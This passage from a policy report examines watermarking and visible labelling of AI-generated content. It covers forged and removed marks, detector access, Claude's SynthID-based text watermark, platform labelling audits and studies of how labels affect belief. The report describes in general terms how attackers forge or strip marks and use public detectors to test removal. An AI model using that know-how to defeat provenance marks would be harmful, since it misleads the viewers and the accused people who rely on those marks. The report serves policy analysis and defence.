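Under the code, signatories commit to making their marks robust to ordinary processing, as far as is technically feasible. Their commitment on attacks is weaker. They undertake mainly to assess how well the marks hold up, and they choose which threats are plausible enough to test. They also promise not to offer or advertise tools for defeating marks, but this promise doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed.

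### Forged marks

A missing mark leaves viewers no worse informed than they would be without any marking system, but a forged mark gives them evidence for something untrue. For example, if someone puts an AI mark on a genuine photograph of police violence, the police have a technical reason to dismiss it. A forged text mark could get a student punished for an essay that no AI wrote.

Forgery can also harm the company whose mark is forged. Cao and colleagues warn that attackers may transfer a valid mark from a legitimate image to a harmful one, which damages the owner's reputation and makes misinformation more credible. Souverain describes the same danger for text, where a forged mark could make extremist statements appear to come from a particular company's model.

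A low false-positive rate does not protect against forgery. A rate of 1 in 100,000 describes how often a detector accidentally flags unmarked content, but a forged item carries the mark, so the detector is working as designed when it flags one. The low rate may even make forgery more harmful by giving people more confidence in the result.

Robustness to editing makes forgery harder to prevent. In Lee and Cho's benchmark, most of the marks survived when an AI tool replaced an object in the picture. One provider's mark can therefore remain on a picture that another provider's tool may have changed beyond recognition. If signed metadata were still attached, it would reveal the change, because the file would no longer match its hash. Text watermarks that use a single green list can also be forged, since anyone who works out the list can write text that appears to carry the mark.

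The EU code has signatories measure whether their tools can detect tampering with a mark. This is difficult because ordinary editing can look like tampering. *Reject and Report* compared several detectors for forged image marks. After blurring, one raised a false alarm on more than 95% of genuine marked pictures, and another on 57% to 83%. Tripwire-WM raised false alarms on at most 1% of genuine pictures after any of the seven kinds of damage tested. These figures cover only false alarms, so a standard would also need the share of forgeries that each detector catches.

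Gowal and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to accept an image as a provider's own only if it carries the right mark and also matches a fingerprint in the provider's database. A forger would then have to imitate an image that the system had made. However, the database is expensive to maintain and produces more false matches as it grows, so the provider may have to delete the entries for older images and could then no longer use the second check on them.

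### Public detectors help attackers too

People can benefit from a mark only if they can check for it, but attackers can also use a detector to test whether they have removed or forged a mark. According to Gowal and colleagues, a provider is least exposed when it keeps both the marking tool and the detector private. In October 2025, Google was offering its checking service for SynthID-Image only to trusted testers.

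For images, audio and video, the EU code requires more openness than that, because the public must be able to check them free of charge. A signatory can publish a specification, release a program or run an online service. It can limit how many queries each person makes only if it runs an online service, and the code recommends that it do so. But the code forbids any limit on requests from authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Providers will have to verify who belongs to these groups, or attackers could claim the same unlimited access.

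A security failure can last for years, because a provider can update its detector but can't change the marks on content already in circulation. The code requires any replacement detector to recognise older marks. If forgers learned to imitate an old mark, the provider would still have to detect it because genuine content carries it too, and could at best warn users that the result was no longer reliable.

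Public-key watermarks, which anyone can check but only the provider can create, would make forgery harder but would not prevent removal. An attacker could check whether the mark was gone, and the impossibility theorem applies to both public and secret detectors.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can avoid adding a mark, so they don't need to remove one. Text watermarks such as the green list depend on software that the user controls, and many image watermarks come from a separate program that the user doesn't have to run.

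Developers have tried to close this gap by building the mark into the model's parameters, so that the model produces marked output whatever software runs it. Souverain reports another approach, which trains a language model and a detector together and rewards the model for good text that is easy to detect. Souverain thinks built-in marks may be better at surviving changes to the model, such as compression or further training, but bases this on early experiments.

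A built-in mark stops users from skipping the marking step, but it can still be removed from the finished output. Zhang and colleagues defeated two image watermarks, one of which, Stable Signature, was built in. Before the attack, the probability that an unmarked image would match the watermark as closely by chance averaged about 6 in a million. Afterwards it averaged about 6%, too high to count as evidence by the usual 5% standard.

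Publishing the marking tool or the detector along with the model weakens the protection further. Gowal and colleagues say that watermarks are particularly easy to remove when the watermarking model is open, and that what attackers learn from an open model may also work against a company's closed versions.

The EU code doesn't exempt open-source providers from marking, but it places few extra requirements on them for being open-source. It encourages but doesn't require companies to supply a detector before they release a model, and it treats built-in watermarks the same way. Signatories that use open-source marking tools have to document only what isn't already public.

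A company that builds a service on somebody else's open-weight model counts as a provider, so it must mark the service's outputs even if the model's developer built in no marking. This rule covers businesses that authorities can find and fine, but Bontcheva and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that people who download a model will leave its marking switched on.

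## Can outsiders verify that marks work?

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate. The news first appeared in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page that the company updated on 10 August, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Four days later Anthropic explained that the method was a version of Google's SynthID-Text and made several promises:

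- The watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers, and readers can't notice it.
- It adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, so it costs users nothing.
- It carries no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation.
- It will probably survive light editing, but not a complete rewrite.

Users can't switch the watermark off. It applies worldwide because Anthropic did not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region.

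### How users reacted

Nemecek and colleagues recount that within days, thousands of people were arguing about the announcement online. The most prominent objection was that a watermark would inevitably damage computer code. Some users said it secretly identified them. Others said it was useless because anyone could remove it, while some said it was impossible to remove. Some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool on the software-sharing site GitHub that claimed to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, which users give as endorsements, within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

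404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected that AI companies see words as interchangeable. That criticism applies equally to Claude without a watermark, because the software would then use an ordinary random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey".

OpenAI built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it had not released it. One worry was that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong flags at OpenAI's scale. *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output, and mentions speculation that this aversion also influenced the decision.

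A more specific complaint was about text that people write and Claude only edits or translates. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a release could leave an AI signature in it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, noted that the Act exempts proofreading. Anthropic's explanation partly answers this, since only words that Claude chooses can carry the watermark, and a proofread text may contain too few of them for the watermark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so translations are fully watermarked even though the European Commission counts them as exempt.

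Anthropic also said in August that it would "soon" offer a watermark detector. By early December it had opened a private preview to organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. The public still had no access, which Stellman (2026) had complained about in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anyone can use Anthropic's tool *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it reads only the signed metadata in files. A university may therefore be able to run the text detector on an essay when the student it accuses cannot.

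### Which promises can anyone test?

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the promises and objections by the evidence that would settle them. Anyone with the right software can test some of these claims, but testing others requires the company's cooperation, and testing a few requires institutions that don't yet exist. Who can test a claim often depends on whether it concerns SynthID-Text as Google published it, which anyone can download, or the version running inside Claude.

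| Promise or question | Published SynthID-Text | The version in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is unaffected | Anyone can test it | Needs matching outputs with and without the watermark |
| No hidden characters or extra tokens | Visible in the published design | Anyone can test it |
| The mark survives light editing | Anyone can test it | Needs access to Anthropic's detector |
| How often does the detector flag human text that Claude edited? | Little published evidence | Needs a detector that reports a score |
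| The mark identifies nobody | The published design carries no such information | Needs an independent audit of the secret keys |

Anthropic's promise about hidden characters and tokens is the only one that anyone can check on Claude itself, and inspections so far support it. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their claims about identity, because outsiders can't see how the company assigns its keys.

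The private preview has made it slightly easier for outsiders to test marks since Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September. Researchers with access can now edit Claude's text and check whether the detector still recognises it. But Anthropic decides who gets access, sets the detector's cut-off, and gives no error rates on its help page.

According to the same page, the watermark may be unreliable on six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings. An inspector who tested only at the default settings would miss this problem.

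### What the open version can do

Nobody outside Anthropic can switch off Claude's watermark for comparison, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two publicly downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. One answer had a watermark. Another had no watermark but used the same random seed as the first, the number that determines the random draws. The third had no watermark and a different seed, which showed how much two ordinary answers vary by chance. The researchers repeated the procedure on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

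They decided in advance which differences were small enough to ignore. Perplexity could change by at most 5%. An AI judge that didn't know which answer was watermarked had to prefer the watermarked one between 45% and 55% of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by at most five percentage points.

| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
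| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's preference for the watermarked answer | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Working programs, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Working programs, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. On code, Llama's score fell by 3.1 percentage points, and the margin of error extended slightly past the five-point limit, so the test could not confirm that the loss was negligible. Gemma's score did not fall. The most prominent complaint in August was therefore mostly wrong about this kind of watermark.

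The detection results are less reassuring. The researchers set the cut-off at each length so that the detector flagged 1% of unmarked outputs. It missed 61% of marked prose at 200 tokens and more than 40% at 400. If every text held the same evidence of the mark per token, a detector that catches 39% at 200 tokens should catch about 72% at 400. This one caught less than 60%, which suggests that some answers contain little evidence at any length.

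Watermarks in code were almost undetectable. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the detector would score the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For full-length prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. Code leaves the model few choices, and 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most samples were also short. Nemecek and colleagues say that the AI Act requires AI-generated code to be detectable like any other output, and that outsiders can't tell whether companies comply for code. But the Commission's guidelines exempt source code, so the result matters more for other predictable text, such as factual answers, which has no general exemption.

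The researchers acknowledge that they used only English prompts, two fairly small models, one watermark setting and an AI judge instead of human readers. Their detector averaged the token scores, while Google's software also offers a trained detector that may catch more. Claude may therefore do better or worse than 39%.

Even so, the study suggests that a provider could mark every text covered by the EU code, which sets a 200-token minimum, and still be unable to recognise most of the shortest ones. Detection rates depend heavily on the test setup. Schäfer and colleagues, whose paraphrasing experiments also used an open version of SynthID-Text, detected 99.9% of unedited 200-token passages at about the same false-positive rate. The two teams used different models and prompts, which can change the entropy a great deal, so a provider could truthfully quote either figure.

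### A million texts

The probability that a flagged text is actually marked depends on how common marked text is. Suppose someone runs a detector with a 39% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate on a million texts of about 200 tokens.

| Texts that carry the mark | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 39,000 | 9,000 | 19% |
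| 1% | 3,900 | 9,900 | 72% |

When 1% of texts carry the mark, most flags are wrong, and the detector misses 6,100 of the 10,000 marked texts. The detector is therefore much more useful to an investigator who already suspects a batch of reviews than to a school that screens every essay. No company has published the error rates needed to repeat this calculation for a deployed text watermark.

### How many generators mark their output?

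All of this assumes that providers add marks. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 popular image generators more than a year before the EU duty began. They chose the generators mainly from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and added ten from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two pictures with each, usually of "A PhD student" and of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files for metadata and watermarks.

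They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Companies that ran their own models did best, with marks in eight out of ten. Of the 15 services that put their own brand on somebody else's model without naming the model, only three had any marks. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used watermarks. Nine systems put a visible label on the picture, but users could avoid it in five of them, for example by paying for a subscription. The other four (8% of all systems) always applied one.

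Several services ran on models whose developers offered a watermark, but the pictures these services produced didn't carry it. Marks evidently get lost when one company trains the model and another sells the app, which is one reason to place the legal duty on the app's provider.

The survey also shows how much outsiders depend on the companies they inspect. Rijsbosch and colleagues could look for a watermark only if its maker had released a detector. Meta, for example, said it used an invisible watermark but had not released a detector for it. The researchers therefore also accepted a company's documentation as evidence of marking. The true figure could be higher than 38% if some systems had secret marks, or lower if some of the documentation was wrong.

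No comparable survey seems to have appeared since August 2026, so the effect of the new laws on these figures is unknown. However, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, audited the detection tools of 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, after the EU and Californian rules took effect. It selected companies that appeared to exceed California's threshold of a million users and left out Anthropic, which doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. It concluded that the tools "need work".

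### Certificates of limited robustness

No text watermark is guaranteed to survive every alteration, so Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers certify the conditions under which their detectors work. Before releasing a model, the provider would state the languages, subjects, text lengths and amounts of editing for which its detector works, and publish the error rates for each combination. The certificate would also list the cases where the detector fails.

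The error rates would come from a statistical method called conformal prediction. For each combination, the provider collects texts that it knows to be marked or unmarked. When somebody submits a disputed text, the detector compares its score with both groups:

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked texts + 1)

p₁ = (1 + number of marked texts that score at least as low) / (number of marked texts + 1)

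A very small p₀ means the text would be unusual if it were unmarked, and a very small p₁ means it would be unusual if it were marked. Suppose the provider has 999 unmarked and 999 marked texts, and that four of the unmarked texts score at least as high as a disputed text, while 300 of the marked texts score as low or lower. Then p₀ is 0.5% and p₁ is about 30%. If the provider has set limits of 1% for p₀ and 10% for p₁, the detector rules out "unmarked" but not "marked" and reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If it rules out only "marked", it reports that the evidence does not support one. If it rules out both or neither, the result is inconclusive.

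With these limits, an unmarked text has at most a 1% chance of being wrongly attributed to the provider, and a marked text has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded. The provider can set the two limits separately because a false accusation usually does more harm than a miss. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unmarked texts for comparison.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the disputed text must look as if it came from the same pool as the comparison texts. A new model, a new key or editing can violate this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so one set of comparison texts may give a somewhat higher error rate than another. It no longer applies when someone keeps submitting revised versions of one document until the verdict changes.

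Delbianco and colleagues tested the idea on simulated text with a simplified, one-round version of SynthID-Text's tournament. At 1,600 tokens, the detector detected the watermark in 87.7% of unedited marked texts. Replacing 40% of the tokens reduced that share to 3.3%, and almost all the other results were inconclusive rather than wrong. In 200-token texts with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector detected the watermark in only 24%, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive.

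These results assume that the comparison texts had been edited equally. When the researchers compared texts that had lost 15% of their tokens with unedited ones, the detector wrongly excluded between 80% and 99.8% of marked texts, far above the 10% limit. This is a serious problem in practice because someone who finds an essay online rarely knows how much its author changed. A finding that a text is watermarked is safer, since editing an unmarked text doesn't normally add a watermark.

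Entropy matters as much as editing. In two groups of simulated texts with the same length and the same share of replaced tokens, the detector returned no verdict on 5% of the more varied texts and 52% of the more predictable (lower-entropy) ones. A certificate that listed only length and editing would not show that difference.

The certificate would at least let an inspector catch exaggerated claims. A provider might overlook that the detector can't tell which tokens have survived editing. For 4,000-token texts, it would then claim that the watermark tolerates the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the limit in the simulation was 20%.

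The simulation only replaces individual tokens, so a provider would have to measure the effects of paraphrasing and translation on real text. The certificate would have no official status under EU law. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that the EU code lets providers keep text detectors from the public while the technology remains unreliable, which gives a company that wants to avoid public scrutiny less reason to improve its detector.

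### What an inspector would need

An inspector checking Claude's watermark today would depend largely on Anthropic's own tests, which the code allows. Nemecek and colleagues list measures that would change this, and Anthropic could take the easiest ones itself. It could produce matching outputs with and without the watermark by changing one setting. The inspector should choose the prompts, because a company that chose its own could favour long, varied prose.

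The inspector would also need the company's cut-off and a detector that reports a score instead of a yes or no. Scores show how much evidence of the mark remains after each edit, and would let the inspector calculate detection rates at any false-positive rate. An attacker could also use them to see which edits weaken the mark, so it makes sense to limit them to accredited testers.

Companies should also disclose their watermark settings. A provider might reasonably turn the watermark off where the next word is too predictable, but outsiders can't tell how much text this leaves unmarked. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the predictability threshold, the watermark's strength and the share of each type of output left unmarked would not help people remove the mark, because successful attacks don't use that information.

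An independent auditor would need to check how many secret keys exist, who holds them and whether any belongs to a particular customer. Security auditors already examine key management in other fields, but no body has the authority or accreditation to do it for AI watermarks. People accused on the basis of a detection result would also need a way to challenge it without relying solely on the company that built the detector.

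Without a shared test protocol, even complete openness would settle little about whether marks work, as the gap between 39% and 99.9% shows. The protocol would have to specify the models' settings, the text lengths, the edits and the false-positive rate, and require separate results for each language and type of content. Under Article 50(7) of the AI Act, the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. It judged the code adequate in July, so it is unlikely to use that power soon.

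Finally, the inspector needs to know which detector to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open-weight model, each with its own key. Running all hundred detectors on each text would increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, about 63% of unmarked texts would be flagged by at least one. The shared access that the code requires by February 2027 will therefore need an error limit for the combined search as well as for each detector.

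## Do visible labels reach people and inform them?

Most viewers will never use a detector, so a mark helps them only if somebody turns it into a label they can see. On social media, the generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to find the mark and display a label. The viewer then has to notice the label and understand it. Viewers can miss or misunderstand even a label of the right size, and much AI content never gets a label.

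### From the file to the platform

The AI Act's labelling duty doesn't apply to people who post in a purely personal capacity. The EU covers their posts mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, such as those to elections and public security. That law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them.

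In three audits, researchers uploaded AI content and counted how much of it the platforms labelled. In October 2025, Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of 516 posts (33%). Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55%. For a second Indicator audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest audit, in which researchers made 59 uploads on 21 September, using 17 files from ten popular tools, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

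| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

Platforms seem to be improving, but the two tests used different tools, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The September figures also include labels that viewers would see only if they opened the post's description, apparently seven of the 36, six of them on Instagram. Without those seven, the platforms visibly labelled 29 of the 59 uploads, or 49%.

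Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, so missing marks explain little of the failure to label them. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both had valid C2PA metadata, and X labelled none of the files from Adobe or CapCut. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read this metadata but sometimes use it only internally. Some failures are therefore probably due to platforms' priorities rather than technical limits.

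Incompatible formats cause other failures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that Meta's image generator uses a different metadata field from C2PA's. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images when LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Three of the files in the September test carried the "AIGC" field that China prescribes, and platforms labelled only four of their 11 uploads. Those files also had a visible watermark, so viewers still had some chance of learning where they came from.

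Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own companies' content. This supports the EU code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could find it if somebody reposted the file.

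### What appears in ordinary feeds

These tests favor the platforms because the researchers upload files with their marks intact. To see what people post, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts retrieved with search words such as "war", "police" and "politician", they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views.

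The researchers counted only content with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have an AI label. The sample is also too small to rank the platforms, and it was taken too early to show the effect of the EU's marking duty, which did not cover older generators until December.

Posts found by searching for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai" had labels much more often. People who advertise their use of AI are probably also more willing to declare it, so labels tend to appear where viewers need them least. Creators also have a reason not to label their posts, because several studies have found that labelled posts attract less engagement.

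Platforms also mislabel human work as AI. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to the vaguer "AI info" after users complained that Meta had wrongly labelled their pictures. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal against a wrong label.

### What is known about China

China has the longest experience with a detailed labelling mandate, but most of the evidence comes from the government. In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote that mainstream platforms had largely complied within four months (available in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Yu reported that the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items and that social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million.

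These totals show that the companies built the system and use it on a huge scale. They don't show what share of AI content carries a label, because Yu gave no figure for the content without one. The 150 billion items include text, so chatbot replies that nobody posted may account for many of them. The rules don't require platforms to detect AI content, so a user who strips the metadata and declares nothing may well avoid a label.

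A survey by the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee, one month after the rules took effect, found that 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. However, the committee was assessing its own system, and people who think labels help may still misidentify content. Yu's article describes the current stage as "basic implementation" and includes a promise of action against tools that undermine labels, which suggests that people are removing them.

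No independent audit seems to have counted missing or removed labels on Chinese platforms. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* supports the rules but describes the label on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as small, semi-transparent and easy to overlook, even though the national standard fixes the height of the lettering. It also reports that detection systems sometimes flag human artists' work, and that seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos in one week of January 2026. That campaign targeted AI versions of classic dramas and historical figures, so the number is weak evidence about labelling.

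### Do people notice labels?

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 social media users from the EU and the United States. Many had never noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them, much as many parents didn't know their television had a V-chip.

People can miss a label even when there is little else to look at. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw a single post with a small banner below the picture, and some said afterwards that they had overlooked the banner at first. People probably miss labels more often in a busy feed. Disclosure labels are much older in advertising, and in an eye-tracking study described in Futurum Careers' *Can eye-tracking uncover the secrets of social media advertising?*, several participants said they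 scrolled too fast to pay attention to them. Those who noticed a "sponsored" label usually stopped engaging with the post, while those who missed it often treated the advertisement like any other post.

If platforms visibly label 49% of AI uploads, as in the September test, and half of viewers notice the label, only about a quarter of views of AI uploads end with the viewer knowing that the content is AI-generated. The 49% is a measurement, but the half is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often people notice AI labels in real feeds.

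### Effects on belief and sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post, labeled or unlabeled, with a misleading AI-generated picture that had circulated online. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile.

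The stronger labels "Manipulated" and "False" reduced belief somewhat more than "AI-generated" did, by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations respectively, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the picture could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

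The wording mattered more for sharing. "AI-generated" had no clear effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post, but the three labels in the first experiment that didn't mention AI all made people less likely to say they would. A law meant to slow the spread of fakes might therefore work better if it required a warning such as "misleading". But somebody has to check the facts before calling a post misleading, whereas software can add "AI-generated" automatically. An inspector therefore couldn't test from the output alone whether a post complied with a rule requiring the "misleading" label.

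A German experiment found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading". In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. The participants rated whether the events in the pictures had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered this rating by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. However, the explanation under the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the two labels were more alike than their headings.

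Labels on text seem to do less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI model for some, labeled as written by a human expert for others, and unlabeled for the rest. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed their views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a news article to a representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK. Labeling it as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had little effect on readers' interest in it or support for its arguments.

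An explicit warning may not stop a deepfake from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The video still influenced people who had been warned.

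### Labels on true content

An AI label indicates how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any loss of belief was an improvement. In a survey that could also detect harm, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed news posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. The posts combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures.

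| Post | What happened when some posts carried AI labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | People rejected the claim slightly more often |
| True claim, AI picture | People believed the claim less often |
| False claim, human-made picture | People believed the claim more often |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

The benefit in the first row was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The other changes suggest that they treated labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true instead of thinking harder about each claim.

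Labels can also make people doubt true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI-generated pictures in political news made people less willing to believe and share a post even when its claim was true. Lin and Zhang, writing in the Journal of Science Communication, tested short science texts on 433 people and found that disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, disclosure also made false information more credible. Most of the picture experiments found that labels made false claims less credible, so The Debrief's reported result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

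A participant in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) said that the AI banner seemed like a warning rather than a source of information. In the same study, a more detailed provenance indicator helped people tell true content from false better than a plain label or no label did. But in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels more transparent, yet the detail did not affect their engagement with the pictures.

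### The implied-truth problem

If a platform labels some AI content, viewers may assume that everything else is genuine. Psychologists first described this kind of effect in fact-checking, where labels on some headlines make unchecked headlines seem more credible, and called it the implied-truth effect. AI labels are especially prone to it because platforms miss so much AI content, and because honest labeling by others can make a deceiver's content look genuine once the marks are removed.

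Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI pictures that each participant in the label groups saw. Ratings of the unlabelled pictures, both real and AI-generated, rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. When analysed separately, the increase was statistically significant only for real photographs, where more belief is desirable. The study was too small to establish whether the increase was smaller for the unlabelled AI pictures.

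*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues observed increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures. A real photograph with a false caption is a common form of deception, and no AI label, however reliable, would apply to it.

However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such spillover. General warnings can even have the reverse effect. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of the videos they were about to see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% correctly identified the single fake, and nearly half wrongly flagged more than one video. This result doesn't refute the implied-truth effect, though, because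 a general warning doesn't label some items and leave others unlabelled.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of the balance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label reduced a picture's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere increased it by 0.019 for unlabelled pictures. If both figures held in a real feed, labelling would reduce average belief in AI fakes as long as platforms labelled more than about 17% of them:

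0.091 × p = 0.019 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.17

Here p is the share of fakes with a label. At the 33% coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes in risky contexts, the average reduction would be only about a fifth of the reduction possible with complete labelling. The estimate assumes the spillover is the same at any coverage. It also leaves out false claims made with real photographs, and including them would lower the estimated benefit of labelling.

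Explaining a labelling policy to users may not remove the implied-truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted even after participants learned how the policy worked. Labelling verified content might help more, since people would have less reason to treat a missing warning as approval. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels in a study of fact-checking, the effect disappeared. YouTube already uses a similar label, which appears in a video's description when C2PA metadata shows that a camera recorded it.

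### A right to know

Supporters of labelling can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. People may want to know that something is machine-made for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as a preference for human artists or a dislike of being fooled. On this view, viewers are entitled to disclosure regardless of how it affects their beliefs, just as shoppers are entitled to know where their food comes from. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels said afterwards that they wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against.

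The reply is a good answer to the complaint that labels barely change behaviour. Wittenberg and colleagues similarly say that a label meant only to explain how content was made should perhaps not affect sharing. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness* also accepts that labels may improve transparency even though they are not enough to deal with persuasive AI content.

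The right-to-know argument for labels is much weaker against the evidence that labels can make people disbelieve true claims. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" on an accurate report may learn how it was made but wrongly conclude that it is false. A right to know is a right to understand, so it gives lawmakers a reason to find out what people think the label means.

### Testing understanding instead of size

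A regulator could test labels on people instead of measuring the lettering. A random sample of users would scroll through a realistic feed at their own speed and then answer questions about what they saw. The standard could set a minimum for the share who noticed the label and for the share who knew it meant AI had made or altered the content. It could also set a maximum for the share who thought it meant the content was false. Companies could then choose any size, colour and position that met those limits. The EU code already expects providers to assess with users whether detection results are understandable, so a similar requirement for labels wouldn't be a big change.

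The questions would have to test knowledge rather than opinion, because a company that relied on people's ratings of a label could pass with one they misunderstood. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how much each label had helped them understand how the content was made, and "AI-generated" scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than "Misleading". But participants also said, on average, that every label had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even though the words "AI-generated" don't indicate that.

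If the law's purpose is to prevent deception, the regulator needs a harder test with both true and false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

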